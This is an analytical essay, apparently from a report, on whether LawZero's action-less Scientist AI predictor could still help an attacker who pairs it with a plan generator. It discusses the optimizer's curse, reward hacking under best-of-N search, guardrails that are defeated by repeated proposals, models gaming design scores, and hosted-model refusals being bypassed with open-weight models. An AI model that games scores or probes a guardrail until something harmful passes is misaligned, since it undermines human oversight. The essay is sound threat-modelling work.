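Scientists already use separate generators and predictors to design things that are expensive to test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating and scoring large numbers of candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A computer can check these mathematical candidates with negligible computation, often as soon as another program produces them. Similar progress has been harder in biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Several AI systems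 have nevertheless produced findings that laboratories later confirmed.

In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues searched for new antibiotics. Generative programs proposed compounds, and models trained to predict antibacterial activity helped the researchers decide which ones to pursue. They made and tested 24 compounds, and seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory. The predictive models had no action outputs, and people did the rest, including making the compounds.

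Seventeen of the 24 compounds failed, which was acceptable because the researchers could test a whole batch. But the experiment had no comparison group of randomly chosen compounds, so the result doesn't measure how much the predictions improved the odds of success.

Reversing a preference can turn such a system to a harmful purpose. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described making a drug-design system favour predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. The system then proposed many compounds that the predictor rated as dangerous. The researchers synthesized none of the compounds, so the demonstration showed how easily someone can change the goal, but not that the compounds would be toxic or that anyone could produce them.

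### Plans that depend on people

Experiments with robots, software and molecules show that a model without action outputs can guide successful action. They provide much less evidence about how well this would work for a plan that depends on other people, such as winning a contract or organizing a volunteer project.

One difference between these experiments and a task like negotiating a contract is how often feedback arrives. The robot arm in the block-pushing experiments received a new observation of the table after every four movements, which took less than half a second. When Alrasheed and colleagues withheld new observations on tasks similar to those in training, their predictor-based planner still succeeded more than 90% of the time after ten steps, but failed after 25. A contract negotiator may wait weeks to learn whether an offer was well received, and can't always withdraw it.

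Training data is also easier to collect in a simulator. Cheng and colleagues collected 10,000 recorded runs for each set of household-style robot tasks, and a simulator can restart from the same position as often as researchers like. Nobody can rerun a negotiation with a different opening offer, so a predictor would have to learn the effect of an offer from records of past negotiations. Those records can mislead in the same way as records of heavy watering during a heatwave. Scientist AI's causal models are meant to deal with this problem, but experiments with simulated blocks don't test whether they do.

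Unlike a block pushed by a robot, people also respond to what they think someone is trying to do. For example, a supplier who notices that a buyer is in a hurry may raise the price. A predictor would have to anticipate that reaction, and the supplier may be using a predictor as well.

Social plans may be easier in other respects. Random arm movements hardly ever push a block to the right place, but many offers might bring a café more customers on Tuesdays, and a language model can list them in seconds. The proposer would then be less of a bottleneck than it was for the robots, and most of the difficulty would be in predicting which offer works best.

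Researchers have begun to use language models to simulate people at work. In *Memphis* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, shops, technicians and client that an AI agent deals with during a job. It works from chats with real workers, which show how these people behaved. Its instructions forbid it to invent a shop or a price, or to add a setback to punish a plan. The model remembers nothing between calls, so it relies on written notes.

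This simulator is a test environment for agents, so it mainly has to be realistic and fair. If it were used to choose a plan for real workers, it would also have to predict correctly which of two offers a particular worker would accept. Researchers could check this with harmless choices, such as how to schedule a volunteer event. They could record the simulator's turnout forecasts for several schedules, assign the schedules to different groups at random, and compare the forecasts with the number of people who came.

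## Whether predictions stay accurate when plans are selected by them

A plan can rank first because it is good or because the predictor overrated it. The more plans an attacker scores, the more chances there are for a large error to put a bad plan first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, in which people who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to get less than estimated. The effect could limit anyone who plans by searching for high scores.

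### How selection inflates a score

Suppose three options are equally good, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts this error at about 2 for 30 options. Choosing the option with the highest estimate does no harm here, because all the options are equally good. The error shrinks when the options differ more. According to figures that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, when the values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the error falls to 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

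An attacker would score far more than three plans. Suppose the grower has 1,000 watering schedules, and the code scores each one by turning the predictor's probabilities into an expected yield. The true yields follow a normal distribution around the average schedule, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. The errors in the scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, and are independent of the true yields. Each score is the sum of a true yield and an error, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41 tonnes. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 tonnes above average. True yields and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that 4.6 is error, and the chosen schedule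 yields only about 2.3 tonnes more than the average schedule.

| Schedules scored | Best score | True value of the chosen schedule | Best true value on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The grower still does much better than by picking a schedule at random. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer may be making good decisions even though the naive estimate of what they will achieve is too high. With errors of this kind, scoring more schedules always leads to a better one, though the gap between the predicted and actual results also grows. The overestimate would mainly hurt an attacker who goes ahead with a plan only because its score looks high enough.

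### Why an ideal predictor would not be misled

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. For the grower's schedules, the corrected estimate is

expected true value = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Both variances are 1, so the correction halves every score, and 4.6 becomes 2.3. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It leaves the ranking unchanged when all the estimates are equally reliable, but can change it otherwise. Suppose one schedule scores 4 with an error spread of 2 tonnes, and another scores 2 with an error spread of half a tonne. The first shrinks to 0.8 and the second to 1.6, so the grower should choose the second.

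Scientist AI's predictor is supposed to return the Bayesian posterior, which already includes this correction. An ideal predictor would have predicted 2.3 tonnes for the top schedule from the start. The ranking follows from the same data as the estimates, so learning that a schedule ranked first adds no new evidence, and its estimate needs no further correction.

A trained predictor could avoid the optimizer's curse without being ideal. Suppose that plans succeed as often as their scores imply, so that 95% of the plans scored at 95% succeed. If the candidates are drawn independently from the source on which this holds, the highest-scoring plan also succeeds as often as its score implies. Smaller errors also lead to better choices. In the example, halving the error spread raises the true value of the chosen schedule from 2.3 to 2.9 tonnes, out of a possible 3.2. The optimizer's curse therefore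 hinders an attacker less as LawZero gets closer to its own accuracy target.

Shrinkage depends on the starting assumptions. If the grower's model assumed that true yields had a spread of 2 tonnes when the real spread was 1, it would shrink the top score only to about 3.7, still 1.4 too high. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a study of online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to such assumptions after selection. In a 2026 version of the work, a single shrinkage rule performs best when its assumptions are exactly right and gets worse as the true effects move away from them. Bengio and colleagues accept that even the ideal posterior can be wrong if its starting distribution is bad or the data are insufficient.

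### Rare overconfident answers

The accuracy argument for Scientist AI concerns typical questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that the trained predictor approaches the ideal one as training continues (Assumption 4.13). Among the questions people ask after deployment, the share with more than a small error must fall towards zero.

From this they derive epistemic caution. A cautious predictor should rarely be confident where the ideal one isn't, for example by giving a probability above 95% when the ideal probability is below 90%. Enough training makes the share of such answers arbitrarily small. But they acknowledge in Remark 4.15 that, after any finite amount of training, some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

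A search can turn a rare error into a likely one. Suppose the predictor wildly overrates one plan in 10,000, giving it a higher score than any plan that works. Someone who checks a few hundred random plans will probably find nothing wrong. The chance that the top plan is an overrated one then depends on how many plans the attacker scores:

| Plans scored | Chance that an overrated plan comes top |
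| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general version of this. If a model badly overrates a fraction p of candidates, the chance that the candidate it scores highest out of N is one of them can be as high as roughly N × p, capped at 1. They also prove that a model with near-perfect average accuracy can still select the worst candidate on the list. Good selection depends on the model ranking clearly better candidates above clearly worse ones.

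Assumption 4.13 could therefore hold even if the attacker's chosen plan is bad. If 100 of a million answers are badly wrong, the predictor is 99.99% reliable, but the code may still act on one of the 100 wrong ones. In any case, someone running a copy asks different questions from those the public asks, and the 2026 paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

The design partly defends against this. A predictor that averages over many theories should give a middling probability to an unfamiliar plan on which the theories disagree, so strange plans shouldn't often rank highest. This defence can fail when all the theories the predictor considers agree about a plan and are wrong, or when the network approximates the average badly.

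Bengio and colleagues suggest using a safety margin to allow for approximation errors. A guardrail can apply one by blocking actions whose predicted harm is close to the limit. A margin is of little help to an attacker choosing among plans, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which plan scores highest.

Selection can also work against the guardrail. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 1,000, and an AI agent keeps proposing different harmful actions until one passes, there is a 63% chance that one gets through within 1,000 proposals. LawZero can't treat prediction errors as a useful obstacle to misuse, because the same kind of error would weaken the guardrail, which is the product it wants to sell first.

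### What happens when people optimize a learned score

Researchers first measured this problem carefully with reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's answer. Leo Gao and colleagues first released the early scaling laws for this problem in 2022. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) summarizes them as showing that optimizing answers for a reward model's score eventually makes the answers worse, and that a larger reward model delays the decline without preventing it.

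The simplest way to optimize such a score is best-of-N selection, which has the same structure as the attacker's scaffold. A language model writes N answers, and the code keeps the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried this on questions with known answers, using a small Llama model to write the candidates. As N grew to 512, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

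They also tried a remedy called caution, in which they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the code subtracts its error from the score to penalize such answers. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers.

| Questions | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
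| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On mixed reasoning, searching harder cut accuracy by nine tenths. The penalty prevented much of this loss, although it was trained only on school maths. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best, so the reward model scored answers poorly there. A good predictor should do far better, so these drops don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

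An attacker could copy the remedy and penalize unusual plans, but the selected plans would be less original. The penalty favours the sort of plan that people already write, which a language model can supply without a predictor. It would also penalize any unusual plan that works.

Another remedy is to stop searching at the right point. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer can switch between rising and falling at most once as the search gets stronger. They call a decline in quality inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to rise throughout, as it does in the greenhouse example with normal errors. If quality peaks, their method can find the number of candidates at which it does. The method needs a sample of candidates whose true quality is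 known, which an attacker could get only by testing plans or finding records of similar ones.

The same problem occurs in design programs. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), a language model proposed protein sequences and a score predicted how reliably each would fold. The language model raised the score without improving the designs, by repeating short patterns, adding long runs of one harmless amino acid, or making sequences far too short or too long. In response, the researchers added written feedback about what a valid design must keep.

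A second predictor can catch some of these errors. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for small antibody-like proteins that spent 53% of its effort on one promising template. Every resulting design failed a check by a different model. Letting the second model decide which templates to drop reduced the wasted effort. But a second model only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, and predictors trained on similar data may share many mistakes. *OPERA* (2026), on automated optics experiments, notes that combining several reward models only partly solves the problem.

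### Search errors and scoring errors in robot planning

Robot planners are more like the attacker's system, because their scores depend on predicted consequences. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), warns that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank existing control policies but still be unsafe to optimize against.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, worked out why individual plans failed. Their planner used the cross-entropy method to search for movements whose predicted result looked most like a picture of the goal. For each failed task, they also scored a sequence of movements known to work. If the working sequence scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the predictor had rated a failing plan at least as highly as a working one.

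With the T-shaped block, planning usually failed because the search didn't produce good enough candidates, and the curse had little effect. In 17 of 20 failures on the development tasks, the predictor rated the working sequence above all 900 recorded candidates. On tasks from recordings not used to train the predictors, this also happened in 29 of 34 failures with one predictor and 23 of 28 with another.

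On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks such as opening doors, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In one case, the predictor showed the door open at the end of the chosen plan, but the real door stopped halfway. The scoring rule was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to pictures of what really happened, it separated successes from failures at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the predicted pictures, the figure was only 0.54.

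Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only where the search had caused the failures, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two predictors. On Metaworld, averaging the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations, without letting the predictor choose, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Letting the predictor choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. An attacker could seldom use averaging, because it requires a library of successful examples and written plans can't be averaged.

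When the researchers stored the block-pushing predictors' weights at lower precision, most failures on the same task became scoring errors. Whether selection makes a planner fail therefore depends on how large the predictor's errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

Those errors tend to grow during a search. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the predictor's error for the first batch of candidates, based on how closely they resemble the training data. Once the planner uses the scores to choose new candidates, the bound no longer applies directly. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk: a planner can concentrate on errors that are rare in the training data. Remark 4.15 leaves this situation open, and it arises with the same method that lets an attacker start from random plans. Each round's results steer the next towards plans that the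 predictor rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

Improving a plan against the predictor's score doesn't always do harm. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) shows a block-pushing task in which a plan with twelve rounds of improvement got a better predicted score than one with four, but the twelve-round plan failed and the four-round plan succeeded. That was the only task in the comparison where the two settings led to different results.

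### Attackers who can test their plans

Someone who can try plans out can test several high-scoring ones before choosing. In the example with 1,000 schedules, the grower could test the ten with the highest scores on small plots and keep the best. If the tests are accurate, the schedule they keep will yield about 3.0 tonnes above average, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring schedule and 3.2 for the best schedule on the list.

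Testing helps even more against rare, large errors. Suppose again that the predictor wildly overrates one plan in 10,000, the attacker scores 10,000 plans, and the other high-scoring plans all work. The top-scoring plan fails 63% of the time, but the top three all fail only about 8% of the time.

These figures assume that the predictor's errors are independent. If it overrates a family of plans, the first 50 might all fail for the same reason. But the attacker can add the results to the context of later questions, and a good predictor should then lower its estimates for similar plans. A reward model with a fixed standard of quality can't be corrected this way.

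To check a model that screens designs, Ma and Zhao propose repeating the whole selection process and testing only the winners. Testing random candidates is inefficient because most of them would never be selected. To be 95% sure that fewer than one winner in ten fails, the grower needs to test 29 winners and see no failures. If each winner is the best of 1,000 plans, getting the same assurance from random plans would require testing about 30,000 and finding none that the predictor badly overrates.

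In experiments on designing machine-learning systems, screening with a model that had passed such a check cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of 25, or by a factor of 14 for a run of 100 designs when all the setup is counted. The check has to be repeated after the model is retrained or the candidates change. An attacker with inexpensive tests could reduce real evaluations by as much, so even an imperfect predictor would be very useful to them.

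Feedback partway through a plan also helps. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a robot planner looking thirty steps ahead succeeded in 36% of attempts when it was given only the starting position, and in 52% when it received the real result of each step before planning the next.

Tests can also mislead. Ma and Zhao recall that an automated laboratory, guided by predictions about millions of crystals, reported making dozens of new compounds, but independent researchers who re-examined the evidence concluded that most were misidentified or already known. An attacker who can't measure results properly may correct the scores in the wrong direction.

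### Attackers with one attempt

When a plan can be tried only once, as with a single bid for a greenhouse site, the bidder can't use a loss to improve a later bid. They have to rely on the predictor's scores and on remedies that need no tests, such as penalizing unfamiliar plans, adding a second predictor or searching fewer plans.

A smaller search is less likely to pick a rare error, but also less likely to include a plan that works. Suppose the predictor overrates one plan in 10,000. If half of all plans work, five candidates give a 97% chance of including one that works, with almost no risk of including an overrated one. If one plan in 1,000 works, the attacker needs about 3,000 candidates for a 95% chance, and an overrated plan then ranks first about 26% of the time. If one in 100,000 works, the attacker needs about 300,000 candidates, and the list will almost certainly contain around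 30 overrated plans that all score higher than the few that work.

A predictor that overrated only one plan in 100 million would reduce that last risk to about 0.3%. Testing parts of a plan separately can also help, as when a grower tests a new valve before relying on it for a whole season. But separate tests don't show how the parts work together, so the attacker with one attempt still depends on the predictor being right about that for a plan nobody has carried out.

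## Which part an attacker lacks: proposing, judging or carrying out

An ordinary language model can write plans and choose among them. An attacker with such a model needs Scientist AI's predictor only if it judges plans better than the model does. How much the predictor then adds depends on how good the plans are.

### Four cases

Two probabilities describe the attacker's position: coverage, and the chance s of picking a working plan from a list that includes one. Leaving aside the difficulty of carrying out the plan, an attempt succeeds with probability coverage × s. The predictor raises s, so

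gain from the predictor = coverage × (s with the predictor − s without it)

In the table, a strong proposer has coverage of 90% and a weak one has 10%. A language model with strong judgement picks a working plan 80% of the time, one with weak judgement does so 20% of the time, and the predictor does so 90% of the time. The last column compares the attacker's system with an agent that proposes as well as the strong proposer and judges as well as the predictor, which would succeed 81% of the time. The difference is one measure of how much the attacker loses because the predictor has no action outputs.

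| Proposer | Model's own judgement | Success without the predictor | Success with the predictor | Gain from the predictor | Further gain from having the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Strong | 72% | 81% | 9 points | 0 |
| Strong | Weak | 18% | 81% | 63 points | 0 |
| Weak | Strong | 8% | 9% | 1 point | 72 points |
| Weak | Weak | 2% | 9% | 7 points | 72 points |

The predictor helps an attacker most when they can propose good plans but are poor at judging them. Its lack of action outputs gives no protection against such an attacker, and protects most against one whose proposals are poor.

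The table understates what an attacker with a weak proposer can achieve. On tasks that give partial credit, the attacker can use the predictor's scores to improve the next batch of plans, which raises coverage too. And if the attacker can keep trying, raising the success rate per attempt from 2% to 9% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 50 to about 11.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with older models. A small code-writing model proposed programs that answer questions about databases, and a separate scorer rated them. The researchers varied the scorer's accuracy by taking correct scores and inverting some at random. The simplest method, which keeps the highest-scoring of a few programs, improved steadily as the scorer became more accurate. But on the harder of two sets of questions, a method that repeatedly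 revised its best program answered only 32.7% correctly even with perfect scores. A perfect scorer would have picked out any correct program, so for most of the other questions the small model probably never wrote one.

### How well current models propose

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and that they double about every 3.6 months.

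The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

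To complete a long task, a model has to propose an approach that works, notice when it's going wrong and carry it out. The time horizon is therefore indirect evidence that a model proposes good approaches, and it is measured largely on software tasks whose answers a program can check.

AI agents do less well on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, popular estimates of task length based on METR's measure are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the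 internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

These figures are a serious problem for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but they matter less to someone who can generate several candidates and has a good evaluator. If five independent attempts each had a 46% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%, though the real figure would be lower because some tasks are beyond the model.

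Coming up with a new idea is closer to a proposer's job than finishing an assigned task is. The largest test so far is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of recent scientific papers, but not the hypotheses, and asked the models to supply their own. The papers' authors rated these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on whether they would adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

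Models that answer without first reasoning at length produced hypotheses very similar to one another's. This limits what an attacker gains by alternating among them, since they tend to miss the same ideas. Reasoning models covered a wider range, though the data didn't allow a firm comparison with people. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so changing supplier wouldn't by itself add variety.

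No model proposed as many "no effect" hypotheses as the scientists did. This is a weakness in research, but it matters less for planning, where the user wants an action that has an effect.

Generating many ideas and keeping the best can make up for some of these weaknesses. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues in which an AI system did this for language research. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and the difference in feasibility was not significant.

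Models do worse when asked to design something that professionals would use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR rated the best recent models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

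### How well models judge

Judging its own plans isn't necessarily easier for a language model than writing them, even though checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving the puzzle. The same training that leads a model to write a bad plan can also lead it to judge that plan plausible.

Bao and colleagues also asked three AI systems from 2025 to rate the hypotheses, using the scientists' own instructions. No system's ratings correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the ratings fell in the upper middle of the scale. The systems also had to pick the better of two hypotheses, where random guessing would match the scientist 50% of the time. The strongest system agreed with the scientist 55% of the time on which was more likely to be true and 41% of the time on which was more feasible.

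Experts also disagree, which limits how well any judge can do on such a test. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) estimates the reliability of experts' average ratings of 98 research proposals at 0.415, with a wide margin of error. If ratings are true quality plus random noise, the scores of a judge who knew every proposal's true quality would have a correlation of at most √0.415, or about 0.64, with those ratings. If the scientists' ratings were about as noisy, a correlation of 0.35 would be a little over half of the maximum.

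An AI judge can have a small average error and still rank proposals poorly. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores differed from a human panel's average by 0.48 points, compared with 0.57 for human reviewers. Yet most of the AI judges struggled to rank proposals as the panel did on novelty and feasibility, and came closest on clarity. A judge that gives every proposal a middling score will rarely be far off, but someone choosing between plans needs the ranking to be right, and feasibility matters far more to them than clarity.

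Adding more AI judges may not help. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) had three AI critics choose the better hypothesis in each of 100 pairs, and their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bao and colleagues suspect that such agreement comes from shared assumptions. If so, a second language model would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

Tests on practical work also suggest that judging is a weak point for current models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that none of six recent models met the standard expected of employees on tasks from the group's own work. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A scaffold can easily fix the first fault by requesting more attempts, but the second is harder to fix without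 a separate evaluator, since the same model would pick the wrong attempt from a longer list. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents now carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Choosing among options with a poor scorer can be worse than not scoring them at all. In Chen and colleagues' database experiments, choosing among several programs reliably beat taking the model's single most likely program only when the scorer was right about 80% of the time. Tree search, which scores partly built programs, needed about 90%. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, picked the correct program from a pair about 76% of the time on database questions and 94% on school maths. That model is long out of date, but the required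 accuracy depends on the search method and the task, so newer scorers have to meet it too.

Chen and colleagues improved the judges by up to 30 percentage points on the database questions by showing them the results of running the programs. The predictor would provide similar information about plans that nobody can test first. It wouldn't need to be better than a language model at judging plans if it had better information about their consequences.

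An attacker may also be able to improve their judgement without Scientist AI. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the scientists' ratings. It then picked the scientist's preferred hypothesis 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the measure. Human reviewers of conference papers agree with each other on 61% of comparable choices. So an attacker's judgement may not stay weak, at least where someone has collected thousands of expert ratings.

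However, that model learned what scientists find convincing. The scientists in the study preferred ideas that resembled their own and judged those ideas more likely to be true. A model that imitates them may well learn the same preference. None of these ratings shows which hypotheses experiments would support. To measure that, researchers would have to collect forecasts before the experiments and compare them with the results. Scientist AI's predictor would have to pass the same test to be worth more than a well-trained imitation of expert opinion.

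### Carrying out the plan

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on a series of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

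So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since.

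When a plan is hard to carry out, the chance of success becomes coverage × s × e, where e is the chance that the person manages to carry out a plan that would work in capable hands. If e is 10%, the strong proposer with weak judgement succeeds 1.8% of the time without the predictor and 8.1% with it. The gain from the predictor falls from 63 percentage points to about six, though success is still 4.5 times as likely. The trial doesn't measure e, because participants had to find their own methods as well as use them, so nobody knows how many would have finished if they had been given an excellent plan.

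A predictor could also help a little here. A grower who has never fitted a pipe can ask how likely different watering systems are to work if they install them themselves, and the predictor should give simpler systems a higher probability. Choosing a plan that suits the person's skills raises e without any training.

Carrying out the plan is a barrier mostly in physical work. In software, a scaffold can run the chosen plan directly, and METR's time horizons already include the work of carrying out the task. Where the barrier exists, it depends on the attacker's skills and equipment, so withholding action outputs does nothing to preserve it.

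### When the proposer refuses

Companies that host language models train them to refuse many harmful requests, and can also run separate filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. A refusal leaves the attacker with no plans from that model, however capable it is, which moves the attacker from the top half of the table towards the bottom.

Even when plan generators are free to use, a predictor's lack of action outputs makes misuse harder, because an attacker needs a second system to propose plans that an agent would supply itself. That second system may have its own safeguards and a different company monitoring its use. If the predictor is also behind a harm filter, the attacker has to get past two organizations, either of which can stop the attempt.

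Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken this protection. The developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy on someone else's computer, and any filters on the developer's servers don't apply to it.

How much protection the refusals of hosted models provide then depends on how far open-weight models trail them. If the gap were six months, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would imply that hosted models could complete tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could. But refusals would delay access to a proposer as good as today's best hosted models by six months, because an equally capable model could be downloaded by that time. Refusals don't affect proposers that need no language model, such as people and enumerators.

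### Which case fits which field

Programming and mathematics come closest to having both strong proposals and strong judgement. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in these two fields, where programs can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Most of the judgement comes from tests and proof checkers, which any user can run. A predictor adds little to a proof checker, and leaving out the predictor's action outputs gives little protection because plan generators are already strong in these fields.

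In laboratory science, AI seems better at proposing plans than at judging them, at least for familiar kinds of problem. Scientists in Bao and colleagues' study gave the AI hypotheses only middling ratings, but a proposer needs just one good plan on the list. The AI judges could hardly tell the better hypotheses from the worse, so an accurate predictor would help most here. The remaining protection would be the skill, materials and time needed to carry out the work.

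It is harder to tell which part an attacker lacks when a plan depends on people. Social scientists rated AI hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field did, which suggests that both proposing and judging are weak. But many social plans don't require a new theory of behaviour. For routine plans, such as special offers at a café, listing options is easy, and a predictor that modelled people well would help a lot. For unusual plans, the proposer may never generate the right one, so the predictor's lack of action outputs still hinders an attacker somewhat.

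The same is true of setting a research direction or designing a new kind of test. METR's results put these tasks in the weak-proposer half of the table in 2025 and near the boundary by late 2026. METR's staff expect the trend to remain hard to establish because there are so few tasks of this kind.

Better proposers would change these answers substantially. In the table's last row, if coverage rose from 10% to 50% while the model's own judgement stayed weak, the attacker's success rate would rise from 2% to 10% without the predictor and from 9% to 45% with it. The predictor would then add 35 points instead of 7, and the agent's remaining advantage would fall from 72 points to 36.

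Language models may also get better at judging plans, and the small model trained on scientists' ratings suggests that this can happen without a large model. The predictor would then add less, because an ordinary language model could do most of its job. Better judgement would not restore any of the protection that comes from the predictor's lack of action outputs. In this calculation, that protection shrinks as coverage rises, however well or badly the attacker's own model judges.
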